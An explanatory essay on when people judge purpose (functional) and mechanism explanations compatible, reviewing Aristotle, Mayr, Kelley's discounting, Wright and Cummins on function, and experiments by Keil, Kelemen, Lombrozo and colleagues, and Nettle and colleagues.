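# When people judge purpose and mechanism explanations compatible

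## What are purpose and mechanism explanations?

The white spots on a newborn fawn have both a mechanism explanation and a purpose explanation. The mechanism explanation is that the fawn's genes and the conditions in which it grew before birth produced the spots. The purpose explanation is that the spots hide the fawn from predators on sun-flecked ground. Both explanations can be true, so someone can accept both. But after hearing about the genes, a listener may feel less sure that the spots are for hiding, as if the first explanation made the second unnecessary. Psychologists who study explanation want to know when this happens and when people judge the two explanations compatible.

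A *purpose explanation* accounts for a feature by its function or goal. Researchers also call these explanations "functional" or "teleological" (from the Greek *telos*, an end). *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) describes it as natural to say that we have hearts because they pump blood and that we have telephones for communication, but unwarranted to say that rain exists for plants to grow.

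A *mechanism explanation* accounts for a feature by the parts, causes or process that produced it or make it work. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes how a capacity came about (how do children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives?) from how it works (how do human beings encode those episodes?). A mechanism explanation of an alarm clock could describe either how the factory made it or how its circuit works, without mentioning that the clock is for waking people up.

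### Where the distinction comes from

Mechanism and purpose explanations descend from two of Aristotle's four kinds of cause. The efficient cause is the source of a change, and the final cause is the purpose for which it takes place. He thought one thing could have several causes at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates his defense of purposes with the example of teeth. An imagined opponent holds that material processes alone make front teeth grow sharp and molars grow broad, and that the animal just happens to benefit. Aristotle replied that coincidence cannot explain why teeth regularly grow this way and suit the animal's needs. He kept the material processes in the explanation as what has to take place if the animal is to have teeth fit for biting and chewing.

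Purposes came to seem obscure after the scientific revolution, and many scientists thought Darwin's theory of evolution had made them obsolete. But researchers kept describing organs by what they are for, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* recounts. From the 1950s on, philosophers tried to work out what such descriptions could legitimately mean.

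The philosopher Daniel Dennett located the distinction in how people explain things rather than in the things themselves. He described "stances", which are strategies for interpreting and predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance toward an alarm clock predicts what it will do from its components and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance predicts that the alarm will sound by assuming that the clock has a certain design and is working properly. The psychologist Frank Keil similarly proposed that even young children have several "modes of construal", or ways of framing an explanation, including a mechanical mode and a purpose mode.

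In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that a purpose explanation is, to some extent, independent of any particular mechanism, which matters for whether the two kinds of explanation can conflict. They borrow an example from William James. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet and stop at whatever is in the way, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Knowing his goal helps us predict where he will end up, but tells us little about his route. Similarly, "the spots are for hiding" leaves open which genes make the spots. Many genetic explanations would fit, so a listener can learn the actual one without contradicting the purpose explanation.

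### Why the two are not logical rivals

Biologists have their own version of this point, and the classic statement comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration south on the night of August 25. He listed four causes and called them "equally legitimate":

- The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter.
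- Over the history of its species it has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues. (A screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays put.)
- The hours of daylight had fallen below the level at which the bird becomes ready to leave.
- A mass of cold air passed over on that day.

Mayr called the daylight and the cold air *proximate* causes, the immediate causes acting on the individual bird. The winter food shortage and the genetic disposition are *ultimate* causes, which natural selection built into the species over thousands of generations. A complete understanding needs both sets. Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a finer division into four questions about any behavior: what sets it off, how it develops in the individual, what it does for survival, and how it evolved. Answering one question does not answer another, so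 correct answers to different questions cannot compete.

"Proximate" and "ultimate" correspond only loosely to mechanism and purpose. Mayr put the warbler's genetic disposition among the ultimate causes, while psychologists usually offer a gene as the mechanism. An evolutionary history is also not itself a statement of purpose. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* sets out three answers to "Why do we have a heart?": our ancestors underwent selection for this organ, cells in that part of the body turned into heart muscle, and the heart is there to pump blood. Only the pumping answer states a function. The selection answer describes a past process, though it also supports the pumping answer. On Larry Wright's analysis of function, a purpose explanation already contains a claim about such a history.

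Some biologists think Mayr's division is too sharp. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, point out that migration is an unusually easy case because the seasons do not change in response to the birds. Peacocks are a harder case because peahens' mating preferences select for the male's tail and also evolve along with it. A peahen's choice of mate has a proximate explanation in her development and experience, but it is also part of the ultimate explanation of the male's tail. Similarly, earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil then affects which traits are selected for in the worms, such as those of the organs that regulate their water balance.

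This is a serious objection to the idea that biologists can study the two kinds of cause separately, but a much weaker objection to the idea that both can be true together. If a mechanism helps to create the selection pressure, it becomes part of the evolutionary explanation, which makes the two explanations more closely connected but no less compatible.

Scientists have nevertheless set them against each other. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who observed that earlier writers had explained the growth of tadpoles' legs as an adaptation to life on land. As a correction, Loeb pointed out that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow even when the animal is far too young to leave the water. Mayr saw this as a dispute that people could have avoided by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. The thyroid experiment shows what triggers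 the growth, but adaptation is still a good explanation of why frogs have a trigger that normally goes off shortly before they move onto land.

### Why a listener might still drop one

Loeb did something similar to what social psychologists call *discounting*, which is becoming less confident in one explanation because you have received another. Harold Kelley gave the standard account in the early 1970s. People learn from experience that any of several causes may be enough to produce an event. If only one possible cause is present, they can be fairly confident that it produced the event. If more are present, the role of each is uncertain, so people become less confident in each one.

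Discounting is sometimes correct. Suppose Ellen loses a tennis match, and either her opponent's strong serve or a recent bout of flu would have been enough to beat her. If each had an independent 50% chance of being present, the probability that she had flu, given only that she lost, is two thirds. If we then learn that her opponent was serving well, the probability drops back to one half, because the loss is no longer evidence of flu.

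The tennis match (without the numbers) comes from Shaklee and Fischhoff's *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (1977). They doubted that Kelley had found the real source of the habit. They wrote 24 short descriptions of everyday events, each with two possible causes, either of which could explain the event alone. In 37 of 48 comparisons, a group told that one cause was definitely present judged the other less likely to have been present than a comparison group did, and this part of the results fits Kelley's account.

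The more telling experiment used causes that everyone knew were present and varied what people knew about their influence. In one case, Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund. Someone close to her recently died of cancer, and she often gives to charity. Adding the second fact only as a possible cause did not lower the judged influence of the first. The average rose by .007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Kelley predicted a decrease. But when people read that one fact had definitely contributed, they rated the other as less likely to have contributed in 44 of 48 comparisons, by .12 on average.

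Shaklee and Fischhoff proposed that people follow a principle of "minimal causation", searching for causes until they have enough to account for the event, then ignoring or dismissing the rest. Unlike the inference about Ellen's flu, this has no general justification, since a sufficient cause does not logically rule out another cause contributing. The habit also seems fairly shallow. In a further experiment, 53 people made both kinds of judgment about the same events and were told to be as accurate as possible. They lowered their estimate 37.9 percent of the time and raised it 33.0 percent of the time, and the average drop shrank to .010.

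Minimal causation could apply to the fawn's spots. Genes and growth before birth seem sufficient to produce them, so a listener who has heard about these causes may regard the predators as unnecessary. This would happen only if the listener took "to hide from predators" as a claim about causes, rather than a remark about how useful spots are. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue from the experimental evidence that people do take purpose explanations as claims about causes.

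There is also good reason to expect less discounting here than in the tennis match. Flu and a strong serve are separate possible causes of the defeat, but hiding and genes are part of the same causal chain. Spots helped earlier fawns to survive by hiding them, which is part of why today's fawns carry genes for spots. Learning about the genes should therefore not make the hiding explanation seem less likely. Shaklee and Fischhoff mostly tested pairs of ordinary causes or reasons, like those in the tennis match, so their results show that people discount, but not whether they do so with a purpose and a mechanism.

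### What "compatible" can mean in an experiment

A person judges two explanations *compatible* when they find both acceptable together, so that accepting one does not make the other seem worse. Experimenters can test for this in at least four ways, which may give different results.

1. *Joint acceptance.* The same person accepts both explanations.
2. *No discounting.* People rate an explanation no lower when the other one accompanies it than when it appears alone.
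3. *Unprompted pairing.* People who get an open "why?" question mention both explanations of their own accord.
4. *Direct judgment.* People see the pair and say whether both can be right.

Someone might accept both the genetic explanation and the hiding explanation, yet be less confident in the hiding explanation than before they heard about the genes. That would be joint acceptance with discounting. A person can also reject a purpose explanation without discounting it. Someone who thinks it silly to say that rain exists for plants to grow will still think so after a lesson on condensation, and their rating of that explanation won't fall because it was already as low as it could be.

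The most demanding test is whether people give both explanations without being prompted, and its results are probably the easiest to misread. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, told people about invented organisms and artifacts, such as a plant called a narp. A gene causes the narp's speckled pattern, and the pattern attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Everyone received both kinds of fact, then had to answer a question "in a sentence", such as why narps have the pattern. Only 21 percent of those who read about an organism gave both explanations, and only 5 percent of those who read about an artifact did. This doesn't show that the rest saw a conflict, because a request for one sentence encourages a single answer and people often leave out things they believe.

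Asking people directly whether the two explanations are compatible probably makes them seem more tolerant of both than they usually are. They see the explanations side by side and are encouraged to reflect, and similar conditions nearly eliminated discounting in Shaklee and Fischhoff's work. A person can also agree that both explanations could be right while believing neither.

### How many people accept both?

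Studies often report how many people accepted each explanation without reporting how many accepted both. The separate figures still set limits. If *a* percent accept one explanation and *b* percent accept the other, then

- at least max(0, *a* + *b* − 100) percent accept both, and
- at most the smaller of *a* and *b* percent accept both.

In an invented survey of 100 people about the fawn, 80 accept the explanation from genes and 65 accept the explanation from hiding. Even if all 20 people who reject the genetic explanation accept the hiding one, the other 45 who accept the hiding explanation must accept both. At most, all 65 accept both. So the overlap is between 45 and 65 percent. If the figures had been 40 and 50 instead, it would be possible that nobody accepted both.

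Where the overlap falls between the limits depends on how many people accept neither explanation, because it equals *a* + *b* − 100 plus that percentage. Lombrozo and Gwynne's data on organisms illustrate this, although they record which explanations people gave, not which they would have accepted. Of 126 participants, 91 gave a purpose explanation (72 percent) and 61 gave a mechanism explanation (48 percent), so the overlap had to be between 21 and 48 percent. Everyone gave at least one of the two, so the overlap was 21 percent, the lowest value possible and well below the midpoint of about 35 percent.

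The limits apply when both percentages describe the same people. If separate groups judged the two explanations, the limits hold for the wider population only approximately, because of sampling error. Readers can't compute the limits from average ratings on a scale unless the researchers also report how many people rated each explanation above some cutoff for acceptance.

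## Do people accept both explanations when both are offered?

Whether people accept both explanations depends heavily on the task. In some of the best-known experiments, people had to choose between a purpose explanation and a mechanism explanation, so they couldn't show that they accepted both. Results are more mixed when experiments allow both answers.

### Choosing between them

Frank Keil ran an early version in 1992. He showed kindergarten and second-grade children a plant or an emerald and had them pick the better of two people's reasons why things of that kind are green. According to *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, one reason given for plants was that being green is better for them and helps there be more of them. The other was that plants contain tiny parts that give a green color when mixed together. Second graders preferred the purpose explanation for plants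 and the mechanism explanation for emeralds. Kindergartners leaned the same way, but not reliably.

Keil took the result as a sign that young children already restrict purposes in nature to living things. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, objected to his wording. People mostly use "helping" and "better for" when talking about living things, so the children may have matched these phrases to the plant without thinking about purposes.

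Her own experiment used the more neutral phrase "so that". She showed 48 first, second and fourth graders and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects found where the animals lived. One pair was Cryptoclidus, a long-necked aquatic reptile, and a pointy rock. The mechanism explanation of the rock's shape was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The purpose explanation was either that the points stopped animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them, or that animals could scratch themselves on the points. For natural objects, first graders chose the purpose explanation 71 percent of the time, second graders 75 percent and fourth graders 57 percent. Adults chose it 11 percent of the time, and 11 of the 16 never did.

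This is good evidence that children apply purposes more widely than adults do, which is what Kelemen wanted to find out, but it is much less useful as evidence about compatibility. When adults explained features of the animals' bodies, such as Cryptoclidus's long neck, they chose the purpose explanation 81 percent of the time if the purpose benefited the animal itself. Suppose that people accept whichever explanation they choose, and that each choice came from a different adult. Then at least 81 percent accept the purpose explanation and at least 19 percent accept the mechanism explanation, but anywhere from none to all of them could accept both. The same would be true of any other split, because the two shares in a forced choice always add up to 100 percent.

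How often people choose an explanation in a forced choice also depends on how good the alternative is. In half of Kelemen's trials, the proposed purpose was social, for example that the long neck could hold up friends who were tired from swimming. Adults chose these purposes only 25 percent of the time, so they chose the mechanism explanation 75 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent in the other half. Kelemen counterbalanced the pairings so that the mechanisms were no more plausible in one half than in the other. Adults chose them more often with the social purposes because those purposes were less plausible.

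Kelemen regarded physical explanations of animals' body parts as "equally appropriate" but still predicted that adults would choose the purpose explanation, so she did not treat that choice as a rejection of the mechanism. Most of the adults who chose the mechanism explanation for rocks probably thought that pointy rocks have no purpose, but we believe this because of what we know about adults, since their choices alone don't establish it.

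In a second experiment, Kelemen began with a short lesson on how scientists think clouds form: the sun heats water, the vapor rises and cools, and the drops collect. Only the fourth graders then showed any shift in their preference for purpose explanations. The questions were about other things, such as a rock's points, so the experiment did not test whether learning the mechanism behind a feature weakens a purpose explanation of that same feature.

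People might also choose a purpose explanation because they want it first. In *A Right Way to Explain?*, McCarthy and Keil (2022) found that adults prefer information about function to come before information about mechanism and, more generally, prefer explanations that cover a whole before its parts. Someone with this preference could choose the purpose explanation and still want the mechanism explanation next. Asking people to answer yes or no to each explanation separately would avoid this problem. Lombrozo and Carey used such yes-or-no questions for purpose explanations.

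### Explaining in one sentence

Lombrozo and Gwynne's one-sentence task left people free to give both explanations, but few did. Besides the speckled narp, their invented items included a reptile called a brollig, which gets its stripes from minerals in its diet and uses them to hide from predators. Another was a garment called a draham. Its cloth is thick because its makers use a special double loom, and the thickness protects the wearer from rough underbrush. The answers of the 252 adults in Experiment 1 divided as follows:

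| Explanation given | Organisms | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose only | 52% | 76% |
| Mechanism only | 27% | 19% |
| Both | 21% | 5% |

Fewer answers gave both explanations for artifacts than for organisms, but this does not necessarily mean that the two clash more for artifacts. Purpose explanations were about as common for artifacts (102 of 126 answers) as for organisms (91 of 126), and the difference was not statistically significant. But only 30 people mentioned an artifact's mechanism, while 61 mentioned an organism's. Everyone gave at least one explanation, so fewer mechanisms meant fewer answers with both. People may have thought that an artifact's mechanism, such as a loom, was less worth mentioning than an organism's, such as a gene.

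People may still accept an explanation that they leave out of a one-sentence answer, and Experiment 2 gives some evidence of this. Its 484 participants first read about two items, each followed by an explanation. Some saw only mechanism explanations (narps have a speckled pattern because of the XP2 gene) and others saw only purpose explanations (they have it to attract butterflies). Everyone then explained two new items in their own words. Across these two answers, people who had seen mechanism explanations gave more mechanism explanations than people who had seen purpose explanations (an average of 1.00 compared with 0.68) and fewer purpose explanations (1.23 compared with 1.51). The effect was not detectably weaker when the examples were organisms and the new items were artifacts, or the reverse.

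All of these people had read both the cause and the function of the new items. Two examples about plants and animals are unlikely to have made anyone doubt that thick cloth protects its wearer, so they probably changed which fact people chose to mention. Only 7 to 17 percent of answers gave both explanations, depending on the examples and the kind of item.

The one-sentence task shows that people are more likely to mention a purpose than a mechanism, at least for these items. Lombrozo and Gwynne were cautious even about this, because many of their mechanisms involved fictional genes or compounds and participants may have felt they understood the purposes better.

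### Relying on both at once

The same experiments include a better test of whether thinking about a mechanism interferes with thinking about a purpose. After explaining the narp's speckles, participants read about two more speckled plants. Tomas have the same gene as narps, but their speckles serve as camouflage. Laks have a different gene, but their speckles attract butterflies, as the narp's do. Participants then learned another detail about narps, such as that their pattern is very dense, and rated on a nine-point scale how likely each of the other plants was to share it.

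If paying attention to mechanisms made people pay less attention to purposes, their willingness to extend the detail to tomas would be negatively correlated with their willingness to extend it to laks. In Experiment 1 the correlation was 0.046, not significantly different from zero. In Experiment 2 it was 0.210 for items that came with an explanation, so people who relied more on a shared mechanism also relied somewhat more on a shared purpose. For items that participants explained themselves, it was −0.042, again not significantly different from zero.

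With 252 people, a correlation of 0.046 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.17, so a strong trade-off is very unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. Some people rate almost everything highly, which pushes the correlation up and could cancel out a modest tendency to favor one basis over the other. These ratings are also about which plants share a detail, and a person could use both facts to judge that while finding one of them a poor answer to "why?". Lombrozo and Gwynne note that Heussen (2010), who studied competition between the explanations themselves, found that people discounted purposes in favor of mechanisms, but only for artifacts.

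### Asking whether both can be true

The most direct approach is to show people two explanations and ask whether they are compatible. *Biology, Society, or Choice* (Nettle, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2023) did this with explanations of human behavior. In the study, 200 UK adults each read about one behavior common in a particular population: homicide, teenage parenthood, a risky display called land diving, or a precaution against danger called blood blessing. They then saw 12 explanations that people had supposedly offered for it, including genes, hormones, evolutionary advantage, motivation, choice, culture and social pressure.

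Half of the participants rated how similar the explanations in each pair were. The other half read that two explanations are compatible if both could be true at the same time, then rated how compatible each pair was from 0 ("totally incompatible") to 100 ("totally compatible"). Every pair came up twice, so each person made 132 ratings.

The similarity ratings fell into three clusters:

- *Biological:* genes, hormones and evolutionary advantage.
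- *Psychological:* choice, motivation, meaning and psychological traits.
- *Sociocultural:* culture, social roles, social pressure, opportunity and childhood experience.

Pairs of explanations from the same cluster had an average compatibility of 64.1, compared with 42.7 for pairs from different clusters. The most compatible pair was social roles and social pressure, at 87.5, and the least compatible was hormones and childhood experience, at 26.1. Compatibility was lowest when one explanation was biological and the other was not.

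People were often willing to combine explanations. Of the 12,672 compatibility ratings, 55 percent were at or above the midpoint, and only 9 percent were zero. But 51 of the 96 raters gave at least one zero, even though the instructions asked only whether both explanations *could* be true. This much perceived incompatibility is surprising, because a behavior can easily stem from both hormones and childhood.

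One possible reason is that participants were not really rating compatibility. Across pairs, average compatibility ratings correlated at 0.96 with average similarity ratings, which came from different people. Nettle and colleagues concluded that non-experts treat explanations as compatible to the extent that they seem alike. This would be a mistake, because very different explanations can both be true. Nettle's *How can I explain this to you?* gives the example of a fatal car accident, which can be explained both by masses and velocities and by the driver's negligence. Participants may also have lost track of the definition over their 132 ratings and drifted toward judging whether the explanations "go together". If so, low ratings exaggerate how often people think that one explanation rules out another.

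Individual ratings were noisy too. When people rated the same pairs a second time, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.43 on average. Nettle and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone below 0.7, but so many people fell short that they instead required only a significant positive correlation. This still excluded 58 of the 194 people who finished. Among those who remained, the average ratings from the two rounds were closely correlated (0.89), so the overall pattern is fairly reliable even though many individuals seem to have had no settled opinion.

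Judging from this study, compatibility depends more on whether both explanations are about the body than on whether one is about a purpose and the other about a mechanism. Among the 12 explanations, the pairs closest to the fawn's hiding and its genes are evolutionary advantage with genes and evolutionary advantage with hormones. All three belong to the biological cluster, whose explanations people saw as relatively similar and compatible, so the results do not show that purpose and mechanism explanations clash as such. A person's motivation is also a kind of purpose, but it belongs to the psychological cluster, so pairing it with hormones combines the two clusters whose explanations people judged least compatible with each other.

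Perhaps participants took "evolutionary advantage" as another way of talking about genes, in which case they weren't judging a purpose. A further experiment by the same researchers suggests that this is only partly right. Another 335 people judged what would follow if each explanation were true, including whether responsibility for the behavior lay with individuals or with society. They placed responsibility with the individual when the explanation was genes or hormones, and somewhere between the individual and society when it was evolutionary. So they saw some difference between the evolutionary explanation and the biological ones, though perhaps not the difference between a purpose and a mechanism.

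Other research suggests that people are much more tolerant of multiple causes. Some philosophers have argued that if a brain state is enough to cause an action, the desire it gives rise to does not also cause the action. Jaegwon Kim thought this kind of argument drew on an intuitive understanding of causation. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2022), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested whether laypeople share the intuition and found little sign of it. In three experiments, people were willing to count both a higher-level property and the lower-level states that realize it as causes, and did not mind having more causes than necessary. A purpose is not a higher-level property in this sense, so the result doesn't directly apply to purpose explanations. But it is evidence against the idea, suggested by Shaklee and Fischhoff's principle of minimal causation, that people generally stop at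 one sufficient cause.

### What a speaker seems to imply

People may also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of one explanation over another. Nettle points out that we expect explanations to be relevant as well as true. If a house burns down, "there was oxygen in the atmosphere" is a bad explanation and "someone there was smoking" is a good one, because the smoking is something people could usefully have changed. So when someone says that depression is a biological disorder, listeners may infer that drugs are the treatment to try and that talking or social support would not help much.

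In an experiment by Nettle and colleagues on homicide and teenage parenthood, some participants read a biological explanation and others read no explanation. Those who read the biological explanation expected biological interventions, such as drugs, to be more effective and psychological and social interventions to be less effective than the others did. This resembles discounting, although participants rated remedies rather than explanations.

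If the relevance account is right, a speaker should be able to prevent the effect by adding a few words. In Nettle's example, the speaker says that depression is a biological condition, but that the best way to make it less common is to improve the social safety net, because poverty and isolation cause it. These claims are consistent, and they give a listener no reason to dismiss the social causes.

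The relevance account explains the compatibility ratings less well. The participants who gave those ratings saw all 12 explanations together, so no speaker had chosen one explanation over another. Nettle and colleagues suggest instead that people think about bodies, minds and societies using separate intuitive theories, which are hard to combine. They call this speculative, and their data come from one country and four behaviors, each unusual or undesirable. People may find it much easier to combine explanations of things like wings and telephones.

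### Comparing the tasks

Someone who accepts both explanations may still not find them compatible. Shtulman and Legare (2020) note in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* that people who hold scientific explanations of natural phenomena also hold folk explanations, and that the two sometimes compete. A person could also use the purpose explanation on one occasion and the mechanism explanation on another without considering whether they fit together.

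A more conclusive experiment would measure how confident people are in the purpose of a single feature before and after they learn its mechanism, and then whether they think both explanations can be right. Each task in the table covers only part of this.

| Task | What it measures | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one explanation | Which explanation is more appealing, given the alternative | Keil's second graders chose purposes for plants and mechanisms for emeralds. In Kelemen's first experiment, children chose purposes for natural objects 57 to 75 percent of the time, and adults 11 percent. |
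| Explain a feature in one sentence | Which explanation people think is worth mentioning | In Lombrozo and Gwynne's Experiment 1, 21 percent gave both for organisms and 5 percent for artifacts. |
| Extend a detail to new cases | Whether relying on a shared mechanism reduces reliance on a shared purpose | Lombrozo and Gwynne found no trade-off (correlations of 0.046, 0.210 and −0.042). |
| Rate pairs for compatibility | Whether both could be true, probably mixed with how alike they seem | Nettle and colleagues found averages of 64.1 within clusters and 42.7 between them. |
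| Rate remedies after reading one explanation | What people infer from the explanation they were given | Nettle and colleagues found that biological explanations raised confidence in biological remedies and lowered it in others. |
| Judge causes at two levels | Whether people count both as causes | In *Experiments on causal exclusion*, people were willing to count both. |

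## Must the purpose have helped to bring the feature about?

Rain helps plants grow, and spots help a fawn hide, but most adults would accept a purpose explanation only for the spots. One difference is that fawns have spots partly because spots helped their ancestors hide, whereas helping plants grow is not why rain falls.

The philosopher Larry Wright built his analysis of functions on this difference. On his view, F is the function of X if

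- X has F as one of its effects, and
- having that effect is why X is there.

Rain meets the first condition, since plants grow as a result of it, but fails the second. The sound of a heartbeat also fails the second condition, because hearts make the sound but that isn't why we have them.

### How an effect can explain its own cause

A purpose explanation can seem to explain something by what happens after it. A fawn has its spots before they have hidden it from anything, so it is unclear how hiding could explain them. According to *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim offered an answer for deliberate behavior in 1948. When we say that Aristotle crossed the road "to get to the other side," the phrase is shorthand for an intention he had before he set off.

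Wright's analysis also covers cases in which nobody intended anything. A fawn has spots because spots helped hide its ancestors, so the hiding came before the spots it explains. Habits learned through reward work similarly. A rat presses a lever today because pressing it last week brought food.

Wright called this kind of history a *consequence etiology* ("etiology" means causal history). Lombrozo and Carey call it a *design etiology* if someone intended the feature to have the effect. They call it a *non-intentional consequence etiology* (NICE) if the effect helped to bring the feature about but nobody intended it.

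Twenty years after Wright's original article, Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that it had "decisively re-oriented" the debate and that much of the later literature had in effect refined Wright's idea.

### Cummins's objection

The best-known alternative comes from Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. He argued that scientists mention a thing's function to explain how a larger system does what it does, rather than why the thing is there. For example, many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Its function helps to explain how the organism avoids bursting in fresh water. To give this explanation, a biologist needs to know what the sac does now, but not how the organism came to have it.

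Cummins thought explaining the presence of a heart by what hearts do is like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. You might be able to work out the height from the shadow, but the shadow plays no part in making the building that tall.

Cummins made an exception for artifacts. Suppose someone points to the upright part of a sundial and asks why it is there. "To tell the time" is a good answer because that is why someone put it there. Now suppose instead that the upright part is a large piece of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Cummins accepted that telling the time is now the stone's function, but that is still not why the stone is there.

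Even with a real sundial, he added, the cause is at most the designer's belief that the part will tell the time, not the fact that it does. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, similarly argues that intentional human action does not have a consequence etiology. This seems right as a criticism of Wright's wording. If an engineer adds a valve to prevent leaks and it never prevents one, it is false that the valve is there because it results in fewer leaks, but preventing leaks still explains why the engineer added it. Wright's second condition needs to allow for expected effects as well as actual ones.

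Cummins also denied that natural selection justifies purpose explanations in biology. Mutations change an organism's genetic plan regardless of whether the change is useful, and selection can only remove the plans that do badly. So selection explains why there are still organisms with contractile vacuoles, but a particular organism has one because it inherited the plan for it. He pointed out that some marine species also have the vacuole, although excess water isn't a problem for them, and took this as a sign that the structure's origin does not depend on its usefulness.

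This argument is weaker than the one about the sundial. Cummins may be right about the individual organism, but someone who asks why fawns have spots usually wants to know about fawns in general. The survival of spotted fawns is a large part of why fawns in general are spotted.

Lombrozo and Carey reply that Cummins was concerned with how scientists ought to use functions, while they wanted to know which explanations people actually accept. An account of function that leaves out history can make sense of "hearts are for pumping blood". But people also use functions to explain why things exist and why they have the properties they do, so an account that rules this out can't accurately describe how people explain. Cummins could still answer that people are mistaken to explain things this way, but the reply gives psychologists a reason to start from Wright's account.

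### Being for something without being explained by it

An experiment by Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, closely resembles Cummins's case of the fallen stone. Participants read about artifacts whose use had changed. In one story, someone made metal tubes as drinking straws, but later everyone in the town agreed to use them only as wind chimes. For other participants, the tubes started as wind chimes and became straws. The researchers chose objects that people could easily have made for either purpose.

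Each of the 800 adults rated one statement from 0 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some judged a purpose explanation, such as that the tubes are the way they are "so that they can make music when the wind blows". Others judged only whether the tubes are *for* making music. The average ratings were as follows:

| Statement | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose explains the artifact's features | 4.92 | 3.09 |
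| The artifact is for this purpose | 3.88 | 4.36 |

The town's decision changed what people thought the tubes were for, but the original purpose remained the better explanation of their features. Cummins described the same pattern in the case of the stone, and it fits Wright's second condition if we read that condition as a requirement on purpose explanations. So someone may agree that a thing is for something and still reject a purpose explanation of it.

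However, the average of 3.09 is only slightly below the midpoint of 3.5. On the whole, people thought the new purpose was a worse explanation, but they did not firmly reject it.

### Sally's caves

Lombrozo and Carey tested Wright's condition more directly, and they also asked about mechanism explanations. In Experiment 1, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three short stories in exchange for candy. One of the stories was about Sally, who owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. It came in three versions:

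- *Design.* The best caves are large enough to produce an audible echo, so Sally enlarges all of them to make the echoes louder.
- *Unintended.* Tourists prefer the large caves because of the echoes. Sally doesn't know this, but she notices that large caves are everyone's favorites, so she enlarges all of them.
- *Accident.* Sally accidentally enlarges the caves while reinforcing them to make them safer. The tourists love the result because large caves echo.

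The echoes led to the enlargement in both the design version and the unintended version. If large caves had not echoed, Sally would have left them as they were. In the accident version, the caves echo just as well, but the echoes had nothing to do with how the caves became large.

The students then read the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" and five possible answers. The purpose explanation was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes", and the mechanism explanation was "Because Sally enlarged them" (or "accidentally enlarged them" in the accident version). A third answer, "Because that's the way Sally wanted them", gave her intention. The other two were irrelevant; one was that Sally dislikes sandwiches. For each answer, students circled yes or no to indicate whether it was true of the story and addressed the question. The instructions allowed them to say yes to more than one.

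Large caves echo in all three versions, so students who rejected the echo answer presumably thought it was true but didn't answer the question.

The percentages below combine Sally's caves with eight similar sets of stories, about subjects such as cats with large ears, hats that glow in the dark and pointy garden rocks. Each student read one design story, one unintended story and one accident story, each about a different kind of object. The last row comes from applying the limits on overlap to the purpose and mechanism figures.

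| Explanation accepted | Design | Unintended | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| Intention | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Mechanism | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Both purpose and mechanism | 86% | 42–50% | 14–17% |

In the design stories, every student accepted the mechanism explanation, so all 31 who accepted the purpose explanation accepted both. In the unintended stories, 18 students accepted the purpose explanation, and at least 15 of them also accepted the mechanism explanation. After an accident, only 6 accepted the purpose explanation, and at least 5 of them accepted both.

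So hardly anyone treated the purpose explanation as a reason to reject the mechanism explanation. There is also little sign that people rejected purposes simply because a mechanism was available. Every story had a mechanism, so if that were enough to displace the purpose, people should have rejected the purpose in the design stories too. The stories differed in whether the purpose had helped to bring the feature about, and acceptance of the purpose explanation fell steeply when it had not.

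But the experiment can't completely rule out discounting. Every story described the mechanism, and every student saw the mechanism explanation among the answers. Perhaps more than 86 percent would have accepted the purpose explanation of a designed feature if they had heard nothing about how it was made. A yes-or-no question could also miss a drop in confidence too small to change the answer.

With 36 students, the percentages are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence intervals for accepting the purpose explanation are roughly 71 to 94 percent for design, 34 to 66 percent for the unintended stories and 8 to 32 percent for accidents. These intervals do not overlap, so the order of the three is much more certain than the exact percentages.

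### Artifacts, animals and rocks

A simpler theory is that people accept purposes for some kinds of things and not for others. Adults in Kelemen's experiments mostly rejected purposes for pointy rocks and accepted them for body parts, as this theory predicts. But knowing what kind of thing has a feature also helps people guess how the feature came about. Most features of artifacts come from design, and most pointy rocks did not become pointy because points are useful. Kelemen did not tell her participants how each feature had come about, so they may have guessed its history from the kind of thing that had it.

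Lombrozo and Carey separated the two by giving artifacts, body parts and natural objects each of the three kinds of history. In one design story, a landscaper breaks rocks into pointy shards to stop birds from perching on them. In one accident story, a hat maker picks up the wrong dye and makes hats that glow in the dark, which joggers buy so that drivers can see them at night. The kind of object had no significant effect on whether students accepted the purpose explanation, or on how satisfying they found it if they did.

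A person made or altered everything in these stories, so all of it is arguably an artifact. This limits what the experiment can tell us about rocks that nobody has touched. But it doesn't support the theory that whether people accept a purpose explanation depends on the kind of thing being explained. Hats and spades are clearly artifacts, and students still rarely accepted a purpose explanation for them when the useful feature was an accident.

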